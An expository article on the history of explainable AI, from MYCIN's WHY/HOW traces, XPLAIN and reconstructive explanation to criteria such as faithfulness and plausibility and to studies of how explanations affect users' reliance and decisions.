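# The history of explainable AI, from expert-system explanations to tests of human decisions

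## What is explainable AI, and how can an explanation be judged?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems give reasons that people can understand and use. People need these reasons for different purposes. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, the loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the software, and an auditor looks for groups of applicants whom it treats unfairly. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) describes similar differences in medicine, where a physician, a patient and a hospital administrator may each need a different explanation of the same AI recommendation.

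Plenty of software needs no explanations, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. They argue that explanations become useful when nobody can fully specify what the system ought to do. A bank, for example, can measure how often its model predicts defaults correctly, but it cannot list every way in which the model might be unfair, so it cannot test for all of them. An explanation gives a person some chance of noticing bad reasons that the tests don't cover.

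### Written rules and learned models

There are two ways to build the bank's software. One is to interview experienced loan officers and write down what they know as rules, such as "if the monthly instalment is more than a third of monthly income, refuse". A program that gives advice by applying such rules is an expert system. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts: a knowledge base that holds the rules, an interpreter that applies them to each case, and an interface for the user. The program can easily give some kind of explanation, since it can record the rules it applied and print them in English. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, did this.

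The other way is to learn a model from records of past cases. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using loans from Lending Club, a company through which individuals lent each other money. They took 1,331,863 loans that had either been repaid in full or defaulted on, described each by six features (income, credit score, interest rate, loan size, number of months and monthly instalment), and used an algorithm to work out when lending pays. The algorithm adjusted the model to fit the records, so whatever it learned about income is somewhere inside the model rather than in a rule that a person wrote.

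In a small model, a person may still be able to find it. In a deep neural network, which can contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the information about income is spread over many units that all work at once, and no single unit corresponds to a reason. A program could print this network's steps too, but the printout would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions. This is why such a network is called a "black box". *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term to any predictive model whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand, and also to models that a company keeps secret. A company could solve the secrecy problem by publishing its scoring formula, but publishing all the numbers in a large network would not help most readers understand it. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine learning, adds that code is opaque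 to anyone who never learned to read it. Explainable AI deals mainly with the opacity that remains for a competent reader with full access.

Whether people wrote a model or an algorithm learned it does not determine how easy it is to read. An algorithm can learn a list of only four rules, while an expert system with thousands of rules can be too complex for even its builders to understand.

### What an explanation can be about

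Suppose the bank refuses an application for $20,000. A local explanation covers only this decision, such as the fact that the instalments would take 40% of this applicant's income. A global explanation covers the whole model, including how it weighs income against credit score across all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people want a local explanation when they need grounds for a particular decision, and a global one when they are looking for bias or trying to learn about the world from the model.

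Explanations also differ in depth. A trace explanation gives the steps that led to the conclusion. For example, the instalment is 40% of income and the rule is to refuse a loan when the instalment exceeds a third, so the loan is refused. A justification explains why the rule is sound, perhaps because borrowers with so little to spare stop paying when an unexpected bill arrives. A trace can be complete and correct without including a justification. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, drew this distinction using a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, recalled that he had known what all the words in the rule meant but had not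 understood why it was correct.

Any justification can be questioned further. One can ask how tetracycline gets into bone, and a few questions later the answer is about chemical bonding. Clancey thought people stop asking once the explanation reaches something they already accept, such as that nobody wants black teeth. A learned model adds a further difficulty because no expert ever had the justification in mind. The records show that certain borrowers defaulted more often, but a person has to work out why, or discover that there is no good reason.

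Finally, explanations differ in where they come from. The bank can use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read, such as a short rule list. Or it can keep its black box and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. This might be a score for how much each of the six features contributed to the refusal (a feature attribution), a statement that the model would have approved $15,000 (a counterfactual explanation), or a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, answer that someone still has to check whether a model called "inherently interpretable" really is.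 Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

### Four ways to judge an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Researchers test it indirectly, since anyone who could read off the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. If the explanation is a simpler model, they count how often it reaches the same decision as the original. If it is a feature attribution, they delete the highest-scoring inputs, expecting the output to change, and then the lowest-scoring inputs, expecting it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the deletion test assumes the inputs contribute independently. They may well not in the loan case, where income and instalment matter largely through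 the ratio between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the general point that each test brings its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses some information, Jacovi and Goldberg would also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a judgment of whether it is faithful enough for a given model and kind of case.

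Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate explanations or pick the better of two, or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, by comparing the words a method highlights with the words human annotators marked. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A bank could train a text generator on letters that its loan officers once wrote to refused applicants. The new letters would sound right, but nothing would ensure that they reflected the lending model's calculations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

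One way to judge an explanation is to test whether people can use it to predict the system's output. In a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a participant sees an applicant's details and an explanation, then predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In a variant, the participant also sees the output and says what would have to change to reverse it. These are proxy tasks, meaning that they stand in for real use, and members of the public can do them in a short online session, which is much cheaper than hiring loan officers.

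An explanation can be judged by whether it helps people make better decisions. For example, loan officers might decide on loans, or doctors might diagnose patients, some with explanations and some without, while the researcher compares outcomes such as the share of correct decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this the most direct test of what the system is for, and they ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

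Success on one of these criteria does not guarantee success on another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject the model's advice in those cases, and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights shows how the model reached its answer. Southwick had earlier raised the opposite worry in *Explaining reasoning* (1991), a review of explanation in expert systems, warning of explanations that leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

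### A worked example

The fourth criterion needs some arithmetic because more agreement with a system looks like progress but may not be. Suppose an AI advises a person on 100 loan applications, each with a right answer of yes or no. The advice is right for 80 applications and wrong for 20. The person decides each application by accepting or rejecting the advice. Because there are only two answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces a correct decision.

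| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The explanations have made the person more willing to follow the AI but have not improved the decisions, because the person accepted six more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice. Overreliance, accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, has risen from 10 cases in 20 to 16 in 20. Underreliance, rejecting advice when it is right, has fallen from 10 cases in 80 to 4 in 80.

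Let *p* be the share of right advice that the person accepts and *q* the share of wrong advice they accept. The share of correct decisions is then 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *q*), and agreement is 0.8*p* + 0.2*q*. Because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, a rise in *p* offsets a rise in *q* four times as large. Here *p* rose by 7.5 percentage points (from 87.5% to 95%) and *q* by 30 (from 50% to 80%), so the share of correct decisions stayed at 80% even though the person became much worse at telling good advice from bad.

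Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person who did this perfectly would accept the 80 correct pieces of advice and get all 100 decisions right. The person without explanations also accepted 80 pieces of advice but got only 80 decisions right, so the two cannot be distinguished by how often they agreed with the advice. Jakubik and colleagues calculate that if advice is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

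Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose the person would get 72 of the 100 right without advice. With advice the person gets 80 right, the same as the AI alone, so the bank would lose no accuracy by following the advice automatically, though it might keep the person for legal or ethical reasons. If the explanations had raised acceptance of right advice to 76 and left acceptance of wrong advice at 10, the pair would have scored 86, better than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) make this the standard in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, arguing that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it adds something. The example counts every mistake equally, but a defaulted loan usually costs a real bank more than a lost customer.

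If the loan officer would have refused an applicant anyway, agreeing with advice to refuse is no evidence of reliance, which makes published figures harder to interpret. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the human's. Suppose that in 9 of the 16 cases of accepted wrong advice, the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Only the other 7 count as overreliance under the definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), because only those decisions were correct before the advice and wrong after it. To identify such cases, an experimenter has to ask for a decision, show the advice, and then let the person change the decision.

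Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. Ten of the 22 still scored reliance by the plain count in the table, ten used stricter measures that take the first decision into account, and two used another scheme. "Overreliance" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers. Questionnaires about trust can't replace either kind of measure, because they record an attitude rather than behavior.

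### The periods in order

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea behind explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason from statements in a formal language people could understand. Expert systems that printed their reasoning arrived in the 1970s, but interest in their explanations faded after the mid-1980s. In the 1990s and 2000s, research moved to recommenders, which suggest items such as films and books, and to software that users could train themselves. A few researchers also tried to make neural networks readable. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004. Deep learning revived interest in the subject in the 2010s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took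 effect in May 2018. Experiments on how explanations affect people's decisions multiplied from about 2019, and most of the reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed appeared between 2023 and 2025.

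## How did rule-based expert systems explain their reasoning?

A group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that suggested which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. Most of its explanations were parts of its reasoning translated into English.

MYCIN used backward chaining, working from the question it had to answer back towards the evidence. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tried them one after another. If a rule had a condition about the organism's category, MYCIN made finding the category a new goal, collected the rules about that, and repeated the process. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as the result of a Gram stain (a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups), it asked the doctor.

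Few of the rules were certain. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true), which gave the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. MYCIN scaled the factor down when the conditions were themselves uncertain. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, it combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so each new rule closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, prints a consultation in which the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a factor of 0.3 and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The last rule contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is roughly 0.74. These numbers resemble probabilities, but Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*,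 edited from a 1983 article, points out that a factor could also reflect how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment.

As it ran, MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each node held a goal and showed how the program had tried to reach it, either by asking the doctor or by trying rules. If a rule had failed, the node also showed which condition had caused the failure.

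### WHY and HOW

By question 15 of one consultation, the branch of the tree that MYCIN was working on looked like this:

```
Goal: identity of the organism
  Rule 003, which uses the organism's category
    Goal: category of the organism
      Rule 037, which uses the place of infection
        Question 15: was the infection hospital-acquired?
```

In one MYCIN consultation, question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of the command (why is it important to determine this?) and then the goal that the answer would serve, which is to find the organism's category. Below that, it prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already met from the one still open. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient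 also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

If the user asks WHY again, the explanation moves up another level, to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. The rule compares the organism with the known members of its category. If a member grows under the same air conditions, the rule concludes with a factor of 0.9 that the organism is that member.

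HOW goes down the tree. Every condition on the screen has a number, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to find out how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The answer cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could trace it to a particular rule or to an answer the doctor had typed. These trace explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they came from a record of the rules the program had run.

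MYCIN generated its answers from the rules themselves. The group had built all the rules from 60 basic functions and had given each function an English template with blanks. Rule 009, for example, has the LISP condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. CNTXT stands for the object under consideration, here an organism, and the template produces "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The other condition is that the organism is a coccus, which means round. The conclusion, `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`, becomes a statement that there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is *Neisseria*. TALLY holds the certainty of the conditions, and 800 is the certainty factor in thousandths. A new rule made from the same functions needed no new text, and the English could not differ from the rule that MYCIN actually used.

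The templates also let MYCIN search its own rules. Doctors could type questions in English, which the program matched against about 50 patterns using a 1,400-word dictionary. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN searched for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, found only Rule 033, and reported that one of the rule's conditions, that the organism was round, was already known to be false.

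### From a debugging command to a research aim

Explanation was not the main aim at the start. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall that Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help with debugging. It printed, in LISP, the rule that led MYCIN to ask its current question. At their weekly meetings, the group realized that an English version would give a physician at least a partial reason for the question, so they wrote a mechanism to translate the rules. This was MYCIN's only form of explanation when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

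At about the same time, G. A. Gorry published an essay on a program that his group at MIT had written to diagnose acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions by weighing the probabilities and values of different outcomes, but Gorry doubted that this was enough. If experts were to use and improve such a program directly, he wrote, it had to explain its reasons in terms a physician could understand and identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that the expert could correct them. The MYCIN group thought that the doctors who consulted a system would need this as much as the experts who built it, but the group's RULE command did not meet that need.

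Randall Davis, who had joined the project, expanded it while working on TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which helped experts enter and correct MYCIN's rules. He renamed the command WHY, added the history tree so that users could repeat WHY until they reached the topmost goal, and wrote HOW to let them move back down the tree. The facility was highly polished by late 1976. Fifteen years later, Southwick found that many commercial packages for building expert systems still offered minor variations on it.

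In 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe listed five reasons for an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users both need to understand the system's knowledge to maintain it and use it well. Builders also have to debug the system, since they add rules a few at a time. Education matters because users who learn something from a system are likely to use it again. Explanations help acceptance because people who find the reasoning sensible on several test cases will be more willing to trust it on new ones. In an earlier survey, 200 physicians had put good explanations at the top of their requirements. Persuasion matters for individual conclusions, because a physician is morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, and so has to understand it and sometimes has to be persuaded.

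A list of rules gives a system's builder what they need to find a faulty rule. It is much less useful to a student who cannot see why the rule is true, and it will persuade only a doctor who already believes the rules.

### Questions that MYCIN answered badly

In 1979 and 1980 the group held seminars on questions MYCIN had answered poorly. Many of these failures came from missing justifications, which the group called support knowledge. Wallis and Shortliffe give an example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. For *Pseudomonas* in the blood, MYCIN recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second one, such as tobramycin. The two drugs reinforce each other, but no rule included this fact, so MYCIN could choose the right pair without being able to explain why.

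MYCIN also didn't keep track of the conversation, so a doctor who had just asked about ORGANISM-1 had to name it again in the next question. It often misinterpreted questions, too. The group found that simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available and what had come up earlier. MYCIN always answered WHY by finding the rule that used the requested fact and printing what that rule was for. A doctor who wanted to know why the rule was true, or why MYCIN was asking now rather than later, got the same printout.

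Beginners and specialists also got the same printout. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that scored each concept in a causal chain for complexity and let users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program included intermediate steps whose complexity lay between the user's level and two points above it, along with any the builders had marked as especially important. If a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answered that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by another two points, which added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

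### What Clancey found missing from the rules

Clancey discovered the missing knowledge when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to rely on the explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could help students. The unexplained tetracycline rule turned out to be typical, and in 1983 he sorted the knowledge missing from the rules into support, structure and strategy.

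Rule 543 shows all three. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule points to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. Its support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Its structure is how its concepts relate to others. The three organisms are grouped because they are all gram-negative rods, and taking steroids is one of several conditions that leave a patient open to infection. MYCIN had no record of such relations, not even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

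Strategy is the plan behind the order of the questions. MYCIN tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it would ask about alcoholism before steroids if Rule 535, on alcoholism, had been entered before Rule 543. There was no medical reason for this order. In other places, the order had a purpose that nobody had recorded. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics and saw no point in asking, but in the printed rule the age looks like medical evidence.

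Clancey found that physicians often could not supply the missing justifications for rules they believed and followed, or came up with them so slowly and tentatively that they clearly did not use them in practice. He also did not think the rules should be rewritten as a causal model. Many causal steps, such as the route by which bacteria entered the body, are hard to confirm directly, and a doctor who tried to work through all of them would be slow. Experts used causal reasoning mainly to explain something odd or to check that a finished diagnosis was coherent. The justifications therefore had to accompany the rules rather than replace them.

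They would have been useful for more than teaching. Someone who knows that tetracycline merely stains a child's teeth can decide to prescribe it when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) reorganized MYCIN's knowledge and moved the strategy into meta-rules, which are rules about what to pursue next. One meta-rule tells the program to pursue the common causes of a suspected disease, and a later one tells it to pursue the unusual causes. Neither mentions a particular disease. Labels such as "unusual cause" link the medical facts to the meta-rules, so the same strategy can serve for any diagnosis. In an example from Southwick, a user asks why it matters whether Mary has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN replies that it is completing the picture by looking into her medical history. This explains the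 plan but not why a hospital stay bears on the diagnosis. The conversion took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors because there was no record of what each condition in a rule was for.

### XPLAIN: a program that records its own design

William Swartout, at MIT, addressed the missing support by having a computer write the expert system and record the reasons. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Gorry and two colleagues had developed. Digitalis, a drug from the foxglove, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but slightly too much of it is poisonous. The Advisor therefore reduced the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

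The old Advisor explained itself by translating its code into English. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder. The program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were bookkeeping, and the output did not state outright that the program was reducing the dose, or why. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the Advisor and say their questions aloud. One asked the reason for a temporary reduction. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a person who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder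 is for.

XPLAIN, his new system, starts from two bodies of knowledge that people supply. The domain model holds facts, mostly about causes. For example, low potassium in the blood, high calcium and digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

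The domain model contains no instructions. These are in the domain principles, and the one for anticipating a drug's toxic effects has three parts:

- The goal is to anticipate drug toxicity.
- The rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model: some finding causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug causes the same change.
- The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise to maintain it.

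An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the writer, begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. For that goal, it finds the principle above and searches the domain model for anything that fits the pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so the writer makes a copy of the method for each and fills in the blanks. One copy will check potassium and the other will check calcium. The writer also makes the program reduce the dose twice if a patient has both problems. It continues until only basic operations such as arithmetic remain. The writer keeps every step in a tree called the refinement structure, with "administer digitalis" at the top and the finished program at the bottom.

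When a doctor asks why the program has requested the potassium level, XPLAIN locates the current step in this tree and looks up what produced it. It prints the goal (anticipating toxicity), the rationale (low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation), and the method (reducing the dose if potassium is low). If the doctor then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and mentions the similarity to potassium. The old Advisor's answer about calcium was that its top goal was to begin therapy and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

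XPLAIN's justifications are faithful in a strong sense, because they cite the same facts and principles from which the writer derived the code. They can still be medically wrong if the domain model is wrong. The method was demanding, since people had to state a field's facts and methods completely enough for a computer to write the program from them. Swartout had first planned to construct the record by hand, but concluded that representing enough knowledge for good explanations was already most of the work of automatic programming. XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the Advisor. It did not help users who were unsure what a term meant, such as the participant in the 1979 trials who wondered whether kidney function could be "stable" and abnormal at once.

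### Explanation as a dialogue

The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California carried these ideas further. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, names three flaws in existing systems. Their rules mixed different kinds of knowledge, their designers left no record of design decisions, and their explanations came from templates or stored text that allowed no follow-up.

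The project's prototype gave advice on improving programs written in Lisp. Like XPLAIN, it derived its specific actions from general principles and recorded the derivation. If it had no plan for a goal, it could restate the goal using definitions in its domain model. For example, it had no direct plan for applying all the changes that make a program easier to maintain. But the model defined such a change as one that replaces a construct with a more general one, so the prototype could arrive at specific changes, such as replacing `setq`, a command that assigns values to variables, with the more general `setf`.

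In a sample session, a user who has chosen to improve maintainability receives this recommendation and asks why. The system answers that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain and that the replacement does so. The user asks why again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability, which the user had requested. The new system instead takes the second "why" to be about its last answer, as most people would. It explains that `setf` can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while `setq` works only on simple ones. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition, and types "Huh?". The system then gives examples instead of repeating the definition.

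It can do this because it plans each explanation and keeps the plan. To answer the first "why", it sets a goal of persuading the user to make the change, then searches the design record for purposes that the change serves. It finds six, ranging from applying this one replacement to improving the whole program, and chooses the most specific one that the user already shares, which is maintainability. The stored plan records what each part of the answer was meant to achieve, so if a part fails, the system can try another way to achieve it. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree that `setf` is easier to maintain, but they can at least see the reason they are rejecting.

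Johanna Moore and Swartout described this approach in a 1989 paper. Clancey later cited the paper when he admitted that his 1983 article had overlooked the part of explanation that resembles negotiation. He had thought of the program as an all-knowing expert with nothing to learn from the person asking.

### Explanations rebuilt after the fact

Swartout and Clancey had tried to make the system's own reasoning easier to explain. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that an effective explanation often has to depart from that reasoning. They write that a trace of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system, but that an explanation for its users may need substantial reorganization and extra information. In their model, first presented in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), a second program handles explanation as a separate problem, and the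 expert system is left unchanged. Once the expert system has reached a conclusion, the second program uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the original data to that conclusion.

With such an explainer attached, MYCIN could have given a doctor the explanation that steroids had weakened the patient's defenses and allowed the body's own bacteria to cause meningitis, even though MYCIN had only matched conditions and combined certainty factors. Human experts also reach conclusions by one line of reasoning and defend them by another, as Clancey's physicians did with their diagnoses. The explainer gives users an explanation they can follow, and nobody has to rebuild the expert system.

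A reconstructed explanation is less faithful than a trace to the system's actual reasoning. Suppose someone had mistyped a condition in Rule 543, and MYCIN reached a correct diagnosis for one patient by luck. A trace would display the faulty rule, but a reconstructed explanation might offer a sound medical argument for the same diagnosis, and the error would remain for the next patient. Wick and Thompson's explanations reduce this danger somewhat because they draw on the system's line of reasoning as well as on added knowledge. They are better than traces for education but worse for debugging, two of the five reasons for explanation.

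### Why traces did not carry over to learned models

Swartout had observed that a translation of a program is only as clear as the program's own structure and names. MYCIN's traces were readable because people had written its rules in terms doctors already used, such as "gram-negative" and "hospital-acquired". WHY worked because every question came from a rule that served a named goal, and HOW worked because every intermediate conclusion had a name that the doctor could ask about. A neural network has no subgoals or named conclusions for WHY and HOW to report.

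Recording the design, as XPLAIN did, does not solve this, because even a complete history of a network's training would contain no principle like the one about drugs and dangerous findings for a program to translate. Traces still work for a short learned rule list. For large networks, researchers ended up closer to Wick and Thompson's approach, using post-hoc explanations that might not match what the model did.

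## Did explanations improve the decisions of expert-system users?

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed doctors about what they wanted from a program that gave medical advice. Stanford was preparing a course on medical computing for doctors in the summer of 1980, and they sent a questionnaire to everyone who had registered. They also sent it to 149 doctors on the Stanford faculty or in affiliated practices who had not registered. They analyzed the answers of 146 doctors, 85 from the course and 61 from outside it.

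One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that such a program should do or be. The doctors' answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are seven of the 15:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
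| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements. The two statements about accuracy scored low, but both demanded perfection, and no statement asked for a program that was right as often as a specialist, so the low scores do not show that doctors cared little about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, but would reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate its diagnoses were. These conclusions were predictions, because the doctors had only rated on paper what they wanted and had not used a program with or without explanations.

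In another part of the questionnaire, doctors on average thought it somewhat unlikely that such programs would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaken their judgment, though opinions varied a good deal. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive". However, a doctor who finds a program's conclusion persuasive may stop looking for mistakes in it, including ones they might have spotted by understanding why the program reached that conclusion.

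### Explanations and agreement

For years after MYCIN, few people tested whether explanations helped users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces helped people debug a system but were of limited value to most users. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, wrote that people had assumed ever since MYCIN that explanations were needed, without any theory of why users would want them. Researchers who studied business software began running experiments, mostly with auditors and financial analysts instead of doctors.

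Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practicing auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. They compared traces, justifications and explanations of strategy (the overall plan behind the system's steps). The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that traces left out something important.

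*Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review by Gregor and Benbasat, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain the power of justifications. In this model, data support a claim, a "warrant" connects the data to the claim, and "backing" supports the warrant. In MYCIN's tetracycline example, the child's age is the data, the rule is the warrant, and the drug's effect on teeth is the backing, which MYCIN could not supply. Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations with adequate justification to increase trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance.

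Ye and Johnson's result shows what the auditors believed about the advice, not whether they made better decisions. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Those are also the fields where a wrong conclusion with a convincing explanation would be hardest to catch.

A justification can even improve users' opinions of unrelated features. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* reports that users who received justifications also gave better ratings on measures such as ease of use. Favorable ratings are therefore weak evidence that users have understood the system's reasoning.

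In *An experimental study of the effects of the use of an expert support system* (1997), Nah had groups of people analyze a company's finances. Some had no expert system, others saw its analyses, and the rest saw its analyses with explanations. The explanations increased users' trust and helped novices learn from the system. Experts found the system less useful than novices did. Nah thought experts were harder to persuade because they were more critical and had more pride at stake.

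A larger experiment found that explanations could influence experts too. It grew out of work on insolvency, where an accountant has to judge whether a company in financial trouble can recover. Collier, Leech and Clark (1999), in *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*, described INSOLVE, a system for such decisions, and checked it against the judgments of 17 experts. They then worked with two other researchers on how such systems should provide explanations. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation provision and use in an intelligent decision aid*, noted that people often could not or would not use these systems, and that less expert users often did not learn from them. Explanations seemed a possible remedy for both problems.

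In 2006 the group published an experiment with 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior. The participants used a fully working system on a complex case. While they entered information, the system offered "feedforward" explanations, which described in general how the pieces of information were related. After making its recommendation, it offered "feedback" explanations of it. The novices used more of the feedforward explanations and the experts more of the feedback ones.

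People were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. The more feedback explanations experts used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. Following it more closely does not by itself show that their decisions improved.

### When people look at explanations

An explanation can't affect a decision if nobody reads it. Gregor and Benbasat found that people mainly want explanations when the system's output looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge they need for the task. Even then, people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get. The dissertation on variations in explanation compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and found that having to press even a single key could affect whether someone looked.

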